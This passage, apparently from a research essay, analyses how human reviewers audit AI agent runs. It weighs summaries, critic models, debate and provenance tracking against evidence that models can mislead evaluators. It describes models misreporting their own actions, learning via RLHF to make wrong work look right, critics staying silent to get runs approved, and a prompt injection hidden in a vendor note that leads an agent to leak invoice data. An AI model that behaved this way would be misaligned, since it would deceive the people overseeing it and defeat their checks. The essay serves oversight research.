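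Current models can persuade people more effectively than experts can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

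The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

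This suggests limiting how much the assistant may write in an audit. But a shorter account leaves out more of the run, and even the restricted models persuaded as well as the coached debaters. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, too slowly to help much in an audit, where the reviewer gives a verdict within minutes of reading the account.

### "Today's models have no such aim"

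In both experiments the researchers told the models what to argue. The results may not apply to audit assistants, because nobody tells them to hide faults and developers train their models to be honest. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) gives this objection some support. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and instructing models to provide only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting them.

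A model that refuses an open request to mislead the public may still write a slanted summary of an agent's work. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) documents that agents sometimes misreport their own actions. A model can also become misleading without anyone intending it, because training on people's approval rewards whatever they approve of, even if it is inaccurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well with people or with a program that imitates their ratings. Wen and colleagues used it on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They then had 35 freelancers and 10 students judge whether the outputs were right. They tried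 two kinds of reward for the question-answering model, one based on ratings of similar arguments and one based on the general preferences of chatbot users. There was no large set of human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their wrong answers. The table covers items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

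| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after | Catch rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59% and 35% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53% and 30% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70% and 52% |

The fall from 70 to 52 per cent would just cancel a speed-up of 1.35. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones passed the few tests the students wrote. One wrong program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full test suite, while the original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent. In the arguments, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and quoted selectively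 from the passage.

The models were tiny by current standards, and reviewers had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. Developers can train models this way on programs with good tests. For an account of a long agent run, somebody who knows the run would have to judge whether the account was fair, which takes a lot of work. A developer who instead rewards accounts that reviewers like would nearly repeat the experiment.

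Checking a model for deliberate deception might not reveal a habit of this kind. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on code from their own model.

So the objection is a good reason to think deliberate steering is uncommon today, but it doesn't refute the premise, which requires only that nobody has ruled steering out.

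### Telling honest accounts from misleading ones

Reviewers can sometimes spot a misleading explanation without reading the whole record. When participants in the study by Si and colleagues had only the explanation and correctly rejected it, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7 per cent of cases). Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the stated reason didn't support the verdict.

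Better models leave fewer such clues. Before training, the question-answering model in Wen and colleagues' experiments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and reviewers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

People are also poor at sensing falsehood when nothing contradicts it. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the conspiracy experiments, participants reported trusting AI more after talking to a model that promoted a conspiracy theory than to one that argued against it.

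Selective evidence is even harder to catch, because a reviewer can check every statement and find nothing wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which one adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time, tried to convince a judge. Judges were less accurate than when two opposing advisers debated. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had withheld the relevant evidence. The steered summary of the invented run also withholds relevant evidence, yet a reviewer who checks whether the agent found malformed records will confirm that it found six.

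Showing people an argument for the other side as well helped only partly. In the study by Si and colleagues, seeing both arguments raised accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent where it was right. Participants became more doubtful of both right and wrong explanations. Because 78 per cent of the explanations were right, overall accuracy fell from about 76 to 69 per cent.

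### How far these experiments are from an audit

None of the four main experiments involved professional reviewers or the record of an agent's run.

| Study | Model | Source of the misleading text | What people could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Accidental errors | Wikipedia passages, in some groups |
| Danry and colleagues | GPT-3 | Instructions to justify a wrong verdict | Nothing |
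| Wen and colleagues | Two models with 7 billion parameters | A by-product of training | The passage for 3 minutes, or the program for 10 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Leading models of 2025 and 2026 | Instructions to persuade; many claims were true | Nothing |

The experiment by Wen and colleagues most closely resembles an audit, because reviewers had to give a verdict on a model's work, could see the evidence and earned more for being right. The persuasion experiments resemble an audit least, because a policy proposal has no correct rating and participants had no duty to resist persuasion.

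Some of these differences should make auditors harder to mislead, since auditors know their subject, can run the code themselves and may lose their jobs if they approve everything. But an agent's transcript can be far longer than a 5,000-token passage, and the models that write about it are much stronger than those of 2023. Bad runs are also rarer than wrong answers were in these experiments, so reviewers have little reason to stay suspicious.

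No published experiment appears to have measured how often a frontier model (one of the most capable available) can steer professional auditors of agent runs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which machine-learning researchers look for errors that the experimenters have put into an agent-written paper, and some of the researchers can question audit agents about it. But the errors are in the paper, and the audit agents are there to help find them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which tests approval prompts that state an action's consequences, calls for the kind of experiment that is missing, one that gives reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and counts how many they catch.

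No one has run this test yet, so the conclusion that approval adds little is still an inference from similar cases. It is reasonable for hurried reviewers who read only the model's account, but how much a strong model could weaken a careful professional's review is unknown.

### Who should write the account

A team can weaken the second premise by having a different system write the explanation. Each choice of system trades independence from the acting agent against the ability to understand what that agent did.

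| Author | Independence gained | Competence lost |
|---|---|---|
| The acting agent | None | None. It may also know reasons that it never wrote down |
| Another copy of it | A fresh start, with no part in this run | It has to reconstruct the reasons from the transcript |
| A different model of equal strength | Separate training, usually by another developer | Little in general, though it may know less about the agent's tools |
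| A weaker trusted model | Good reason to expect no deliberate deception | It misses subtle faults and may believe the agent's explanations |
| Fixed code | No aims, and the same output every time | It can't interpret anything and reports only what someone programmed it to report |

The acting agent's knowledge is less reliable than it looks. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), small open models wrote summaries so that a successor could continue their work. One summary recorded that a colleague had approved a change, although he had since withdrawn his approval. Others contained invented restrictions, which looks more like carelessness than concealment.

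Errors of this kind can spread to any author that relies on the agent's text. When the researchers planted a false approval in the summaries, successors took the supposedly approved action in 53 of 142 runs. Neutral wording reduced that number to 1. A fresh copy is therefore more independent if it works from the tool calls and their results rather than the agent's summary. Even then, it may share any tendency the agent has to hide certain actions.

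Using another developer's model seems to solve this. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a related arrangement, in which a second model follows a person's conversation with a possibly misaligned one and can send the person private warnings. How much a second model adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. One measure, called error consistency, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

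similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each misjudge 10 per cent of runs and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 per cent of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and both misjudge the same 1 per cent. With a similarity of 0.5, they agree on 91 per cent and both misjudge the same 5.5 per cent, so the second model repeats 55 per cent of the first one's mistakes instead of 10 per cent.

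Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A team that replaces its assistant with a strong model from another developer may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

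Models also give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B's 41. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

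These correlations come from exam questions answered by models that are now old, and nobody knows how far they carry over to agent transcripts. They also cover only mistakes, and two models could share many blind spots without sharing any tendency to deceive, or the reverse. A different developer's model is probably a better safeguard against one model's hidden habit than against a fault that all strong models overlook.

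A weaker trusted model would not deceive the reviewer on purpose, but the agent may mislead it into giving a false explanation. In *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024), GPT-3.5's accuracy on exam questions fell sharply after it read deceptive explanations, even when they came from Llama-2 7B, a small model. Withholding the agent's prose from the trusted model, as Anthropic does in auto mode, reduces this risk but also removes the legitimate reasons that the prose contains.

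In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, however, small models trained for a task correctly answered some questions that larger models still got wrong after training on the correct answers. Perfectly combining the two would have raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points over the larger models alone. So a weaker trusted model may miss much that the acting agent understood but notice a few things the agent missed.

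Fixed code would work surprisingly well on the invented run. A script that compares the results table before and after would report "312 of 400 (78.0%) changed to 312 of 360 (86.7%)", and a reviewer who knows the instruction would see the problem immediately. But the script can't determine whether a change was allowed, and it works only if someone thought to compare the tables. For an unfamiliar task, a person may not know which comparisons to program. Code is best suited to reporting the facts that every review needs, and a model can help interpret them, provided the reviewer can tell the facts from the interpretation.

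### What steering does to the budget

Faster review of a random sample still pays if few bad runs are steered. Take the team with 100 hours, which reviews 300 runs without an assistant and 405 with one, a speed-up of 1.35. Five per cent of its runs are bad, and it normally catches 60 per cent of those it reviews. Suppose the assistant's accounts leave that rate alone for ordinary bad runs but lower it to 20 per cent for steered ones. If q is the steered share of the bad runs, then

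average catch rate = 60% − (40% × q)

| Steered share of bad runs | Average catch rate | Bad runs caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 12.2 |
| 10% | 56% | 11.3 |
| 39% | 44% | 9.0 |
| 100% | 20% | 4.1 |

Without the assistant, the team catches 9, so the speed-up no longer increases the number caught once steered runs exceed about 39 per cent of the bad ones. The 20 per cent figure is a pessimistic assumption. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on general user preferences lowered the catch rate from 53 to 30 per cent. If steering lowered it by the same proportion, the threshold would be about 59 per cent.

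If most bad runs come from honest mistakes, q seems likely to stay well below either threshold. But the calculation counts a mislabelled file and a leaked password as one catch each. If q is instead the share of all harm that comes from steered runs, the threshold is still 39 per cent, but a few very harmful runs can be enough to reach it.

Suppose steered runs are 10 per cent of bad runs and each does ten times as much harm as an ordinary bad run. They then account for 10 × 10 / (10 × 10 + 90 × 1), or 53 per cent, of the harm. The results below count the harm from an ordinary bad run as one unit.

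| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs reviewed | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Bad runs caught | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Harm in the runs caught | 17.1 units | 15.0 units |

With the assistant, the team catches 26 per cent more bad runs but 12 per cent less harm. At this share of steered runs, the assistant no longer increases the amount of harm caught once a steered run does about 5.7 times the harm of an ordinary one.

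Counting by harm matters more than a simple count because deliberate steering wouldn't be spread randomly across runs. A model that hides some of its actions would benefit most from hiding those a reviewer would certainly reject, and these are likely to be among the most harmful. Wen and colleagues found a different kind of steering, in which a model learns to make all its work look good, whether its errors are trivial or grave. A simple count is a reasonably good measure of that kind.

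The harm is also harder to see, since a count of catches leaves out the runs that the reviewer misses because of steering. A team that tracks only that count would record an improvement from 9 to 11.3 and might use the assistant for more of its work.

The comparison may somewhat understate the assistant's value. It assumes that an unassisted reviewer catches steered runs as often as any others, but an agent trying to get a bad action approved can also write misleading notes into the transcript. If those notes lowered the unassisted catch rate for steered runs from 60 to 40 per cent, the team would catch 14.1 units of harm without the assistant, less than the 15.0 it would catch with it.

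When a person must approve every run, no extra coverage offsets the loss. With the same catch rates and 10 bad runs, one of them steered, the average number the reviewer catches falls only from 6 to 5.6, but the probability of stopping the steered run falls from 60 to 20 per cent. That run may do more harm than the other nine together.

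## Tools that look for faults instead of explaining

A team can also use the assistant as a critic, asking it for the best case against approving the run instead of an explanation of it. If one objection is that step 112 of the invented run drops sound records, the reviewer can open the script and the records to check.

Tools that look for faults are based on the premise that a fault is easier to check than to find. A reviewer might read for 40 minutes to find a faulty step, but need only a few minutes to check it once a tool has identified the step and the problem. This isn't true of every fault; for instance, if the tool reports that the agent never tested a change, the reviewer may have to search the whole transcript to be sure.

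### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model on human-written critiques, then asked reviewers to list everything wrong with a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In half of the reviews, the reviewer also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The same model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect.

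Reviewers found the deliberate flaw in the misleading summaries 45 per cent of the time with the critiques and 27 per cent without. The people who wrote those summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted reviewers' objections valid, against 73 per cent for unassisted reviewers, so the assisted reviewers weren't just accepting every complaint. In the model's own summaries, assisted reviewers found something to criticise 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for unassisted reviewers.

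The critiques saved no appreciable time, so the speed-up in the budget formula is about 1, but they made the catch rate 1.67 times as high. This kind of assistance would therefore also help at an approval gate. Even with the critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws in passages of fewer than 4,000 tokens.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model reports every flaw it can detect. They compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. In the first, the model only estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged how serious the stated flaw was. The first method picked better summaries, and its advantage didn't shrink in larger models.

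The models could apparently detect some flaws that they didn't describe, though they may not have identified what the flaws were. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor. On two of four simpler tasks, including addition, the critiques did better than the estimates. Still, a critic's numerical estimate may be informative to a reviewer even when its written objections are weak.

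### Critiques of code

Two years later, OpenAI tried critics on harder material. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors put subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

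Contractors from the same pool also reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these contractors did. The contractors who planted the bugs had to check that a critic sometimes missed them, so the bugs weren't chosen to suit the models. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models, but that the typical contractor OpenAI used could not.

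In another arm, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they mostly filtered CriticGPT's list. If reviewers of agent runs do the same, they usually won't add faults that the critic leaves out.

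OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so in 6 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers rather than helping people judge them, but a team would benefit from either.

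CriticGPT was tested on short pieces of code, mostly without the connections between distant steps that make agent runs hard to review. The experiment therefore supports the premise for faults that a critic can point to in one place. The deletion at step 112 is only partly that kind of fault.

### Two models arguing before a person

Researchers usually compare debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a person, with a single adviser who is wrong half the time.

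Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a conversation with a single adviser. Much of the harm came from advisers who argued for the wrong answer. In 140 sessions, such an adviser faced a participant who was right at first, and the participant was still right afterwards in only 49.3 per cent of them.

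A newer experiment had a similar result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific developments. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. The gain from debate may be smaller than it looks, because people who simply guessed again would also have moved from 41 towards 50 per cent.

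After a debate, participants' confidence still helped to predict whether they were right. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3 per cent of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the Microsoft study of displays with check marks, by contrast, people were about as confident in their wrong approvals as in their right ones.

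A full debate takes time to read. Sessions in the Covid-19 experiment averaged about 11 minutes per claim, and an agent's run contains many claims. Further rounds of argument may not be worth that time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used models as judges of code and logic puzzles and found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer exchange.

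The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, where it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. There, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less after reading the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently, but the result suggests that even a tool that looks for faults can lead a reviewer to check less.

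### What false alarms cost

A false accusation usually does less harm than a false reassurance, because it points the reviewer to the evidence that can refute it. If the critic wrongly flags step 87 for deleting a file the tests need, the reviewer opens that step, sees that it only renamed the file, and loses a few minutes. But if a summary wrongly lists the reported results as unchanged, the reviewer has no reason to open any step, and the researcher may publish the inflated 86.7 per cent.

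The minutes add up, however, when most runs are good. If p is the share of runs that are bad, h the share of bad runs that the critic rightly flags, and a the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, then

false alarms per real find = ((1 − p) × a) / (p × h)

Tests of AI reviewers on research papers offer a rough guide to h and a. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports false-positive rates below 10 per cent for most systems on papers without planted errors.

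Suppose a critic of agent runs flags 70 per cent of bad runs and 10 per cent of good ones. If 10 of the team's 200 runs are bad, it rightly flags 7 and wrongly flags 19, or 2.7 false alarms per real find. At 20 minutes per flag, the reviewer spends 8 hours and 40 minutes checking all 26, including 6 hours and 20 minutes on false alarms. The table shows how this changes when bad runs are rarer. It assumes that the reviewer recognises every real fault the critic points out, and that an unassisted reviewer takes 40 minutes per run and catches 60 per cent of the bad ones.

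| Share of runs that are bad | False alarms per real find | Checking time per real find | Unassisted reading time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 1% | 14 | 5 hours | 111 hours |
| 0.1% | 143 | 48 hours | 1,111 hours |

The critic saves a great deal of time per bad run caught, even with 143 false alarms for each one. But catching one takes 48 hours of checking, which is worthwhile only if missing a bad run would do more harm than losing that time.

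The assumed false-alarm rate of 10 per cent may also be too low for long runs, which give a critic more steps to object to. A critic that wrongly objects to one step in 1,000, independently of the others, will raise a false alarm in about one in six good runs of 180 steps.

A false alarm wastes the reviewer's time. If the reviewer believes it, the team also rejects good work, and someone may damage that work while trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

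### When people stop checking

A reviewer who has just dismissed 14 false alarms may not look closely at the next flag. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary code review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. The projects adopted 56.5 per cent of code suggestions from people but only 16.6 per cent of those from AI agents. Between 85 and 87 per cent of the conversations started by AI agents ended after the agent's first comment.

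A suggestion that nobody adopts may be correct but not worth the work, and Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how many real faults developers ignored. Still, people who get little use from a tool's comments have good reason to stop reading them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists complaints that AI comments were too numerous and that they missed some important issues.

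OpenAI chose to limit false alarms in the code reviewer it now uses, even though a stricter threshold means the tool misses more real bugs. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI's staff change their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments, which makes the comments worth reading. McAleese and colleagues measured the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms with CriticGPT, whose longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. They didn't know which balance would serve reviewers best.

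Better training could improve both sides of the trade-off. A developer could reward a critic only for faults that someone has confirmed in the record, and penalise it for false ones. CriticGPT's training partly did this, because the raters knew which bugs they had planted. But the raters also scored overall quality, and a critic that learns to please raters might learn to make convincing false accusations, much as the models trained by Wen and colleagues learned to defend wrong answers.

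Confirming faults takes time, but reviewers already do it when they check flags, so an audit could supply some of the training data. That data would not include faults that both the critic and the reviewer missed.

### Critics that resemble the agent

A critic adds little if it overlooks the same faults as the agent, and in practice the two are often the same model. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed code written by an AI agent, and in 94 per cent of them it was reviewing its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) explains that OpenAI's code reviewer, which checks all of the company's internal pull requests, is part of the same Codex model that writes code.

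Self-criticism can still work for ordinary mistakes. In the experiment on summaries, the same model wrote some of the summaries and all of the critiques, and people found more flaws with the critiques than without them. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, even though it was harder to fault. But if a model treats the 40 failing records as a cleaning problem at step 109, another copy of it may well accept that.

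Shared aims, such as a tendency to hide certain actions, would be worse. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes the same weakness in debate, where advanced models might collaborate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

Using several different critics reduces the problem. Litvak found that all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), pooling raised coverage from 71.6 to 83.3 per cent. Both results concern accidental blind spots, and the gains may be smaller when the critics make similar errors.

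The false alarms also accumulate, and Litvak didn't count them. Suppose the team adds a second critic with the same rates as the first and independent errors. Together they flag, on average, 9.1 of the 10 bad runs and 36 of the 190 good ones. The second critic catches 2.1 more bad runs and raises 17 more false alarms, or about 8 for each extra bad run caught. At 20 minutes per flag, each extra bad run takes about 3 hours of checking to catch, compared with 22 hours of unassisted reading.

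### When the critic has no objection

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, which he had made by deleting information from a paper. Agents' faults can be omissions too, such as a skipped check or a closing message that doesn't mention the 34 sound records. If the critic misses an omission, its page looks the same as it would for a good run.

The absence of an objection is some evidence that a run is good. In the example with one critic, 174 of the 200 runs receive no objection and 3 of these are bad, so the share of bad runs falls from 5 per cent overall to 1.7 per cent among runs without objections. A good run is 3 times as likely as a bad one to receive no objection (0.90 / 0.30, calculated in the same way as the ratio for approvals).

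That figure assumes that the critic misses faults by accident. If it always stays silent to get certain runs approved, the ratio for those runs is 0.90 / 1, and silence is no evidence in their favour. An untrusted critic can mislead a reviewer without making a false accusation that the reviewer could expose, for example by raising a trivial complaint about step 87 and leaving out step 112. The limited harm from false accusations therefore gives no protection against such omissions.

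No published experiment appears to have measured how often reviewers assume that work is sound because a critic model flagged nothing. The omission errors known from older automation suggest that reviewers would make this assumption, as does the way contractors used CriticGPT's lists. Trębacz names developers' overreliance on OpenAI's code reviewer as one of the risks the tool has created.

A tool can make the problem worse by treating the absence of a reported fault as approval. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude models code patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the patch anyway, and in 106 it passed the patch without raising any concern. A screen that showed only "passed" would look identical in both cases. The concerns weren't necessarily about the actual defect,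 but seeing them would have given a human reviewer somewhere to start checking.

A critic's screen should therefore never present "no problems found" as a verdict. It could show any concerns without a verdict and list what the critic did and didn't examine, for instance that the critic read the script at step 112 but not the 40 records. Another option is to require the critic to give its strongest objection to every run and estimate how likely that objection is to be right. Saunders and colleagues did something similar when they made their model criticise even perfect summaries.

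Checking an objection to each of the 200 runs would take 67 hours, and the team has 40. It could spend 30 hours on the 90 objections with the critic's highest estimates, and the remaining 10 hours reading 15 of the other 110 runs in full, chosen at random. Those full readings are the only part of the plan that doesn't depend on the critic. Reviewers might still assume that a low estimate means a run has no fault, and a critic that was hiding a fault could give its objection a low estimate.

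## Explanations tied to evidence the agent did not write

A reviewer who accepts a model's summary, or who assumes a action is fine because a critic model raised no objection, relies on that model to be honest. An assistant can reduce that reliance by making claims that the reviewer can quickly check against a record of what the agent did.

### The cost of verification

Claims differ in how much time and effort they take to verify. In the invented run, a reviewer can check "The score rose from 78.0 to 86.7 per cent" in a few seconds by opening both versions of the results table. Checking "The agent removed only malformed records" might take 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the script and look at 40 records.

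This difference affects whether checking makes sense at all. Rearranging the earlier condition for a worthwhile check, p × d × L > c, shows what share of claims must be wrong before checking pays:

p > c / (d × L)

The earlier figures assume that a missed error wastes 10 hours (L) and that a check reveals half of all errors (d). On those figures, a 30-minute check (c) is worthwhile only if more than 1 claim in 10 is wrong. For a 10-second check the threshold falls to 1 in 1,800, so it is worth checking almost every claim, however much the reviewer trusts the assistant.

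When a reviewer can check a claim this easily, it matters much less who makes it than when the reviewer has to take it on trust. Even an untrusted model can usefully report that the score rose by 8.7 points, because the reviewer can open the two tables and see whether it did. Making checks easier also reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

A quick check must also be able to expose the error. Suppose the assistant writes that the 40 records were malformed and links to step 114. The reviewer follows the link, finds the note "remove malformed records", and takes the claim as confirmed within five seconds. But the agent wrote that note, so d is close to zero. A link to the 40 records would take longer to check but could show that the claim is false. The citations in the default-judgment trial were useful in this way because they led to the case file, not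 to the assistant's own reasoning.

### Recording what each file was made from

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an approval screen built on evidence the agent did not write. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

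A recorder that the agent can't modify logs each tool call as it happens, with the actual arguments and effects. A second program, the lineage tracker, uses this log to keep a list of sources for every file. When the agent writes a new file from several inputs, the tracker applies the rule

sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ … ∪ sources(input k)

A new file inherits at least all the sources of everything that went into it. If the agent reads the raw rows and writes report.csv, the raw rows become a source of report.csv and of any later copy, whatever the agent names it. The tracker never reads the agent's messages, so the agent can't change the list of sources by calling the file "summary totals".

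The rule is deliberately cautious. A file that contained only totals would also have the raw rows among its sources, because the agent needed them to calculate the totals. The list of sources therefore doesn't show whether the agent copied the rows or added them up, so someone has to check the recorded operation. If part of the log is missing, the system returns "unknown".

In the invented run, the tracker would connect the results table from step 171 to the file of 360 records that the script wrote at step 112, and that file to the original 400 records. The assistant could then state, "The new table comes from a file that omits 40 of the original records," and link to both steps. Making that connection was the hardest part of the review. The reviewer would still have to find out whether removing the 40 records was justified.

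### Four screens for the same decision

The researchers tested the approval screen on 80 volunteers. Twenty people used each of four screens, and each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests would have broken the user's rules. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request.

The first screen, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third, a chronological log, also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier event. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined them into a single statement of the action's consequence, with links to the events behind it. For report.csv, the statement showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the proposed email would send it to the auditor. It did not label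 this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the user's instructions.

The last column of the table gives the approval ratio, where 1 would mean that an approval is no evidence of safety.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 1.67 |
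| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 2.08 |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 2.69 |
| Consequence statement | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 3.55 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 37 between the first screen and the last, and showing people the facts in any form accounted for 27 of the 37. The effect of assembling the facts into a statement is uncertain. After adjusting for task type, task length and decision order, the researchers estimate that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

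If 1 request in 100 is unsafe, 0.60 per cent of the requests approved with the conventional prompt are unsafe, compared with 0.28 per cent of those approved with the consequence statement. An approval is therefore better evidence of safety when reviewers see the consequence statement, but they still let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The fourth screen had the highest catch rate, which is what matters at an approval gate, but in a sampled audit the extra reading time matters too. If median times are used as a rough substitute for averages, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence statement multiplies the number of catches by (16.3 / 33.2) × (75.8 / 45.0), or 0.83. The team would catch 17 per cent fewer unsafe requests because it would review only about half as many requests in the same time. But the statement was faster than the log and at least as accurate,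 and the same formula shows that replacing the log with it multiplies catches by 1.31.

Participants scored 81.7 per cent on comprehension questions with the statement and 76.7 per cent with the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the statement. This is encouraging after the false confidence in the Microsoft studies, though both differences could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the statement gave no advantage, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

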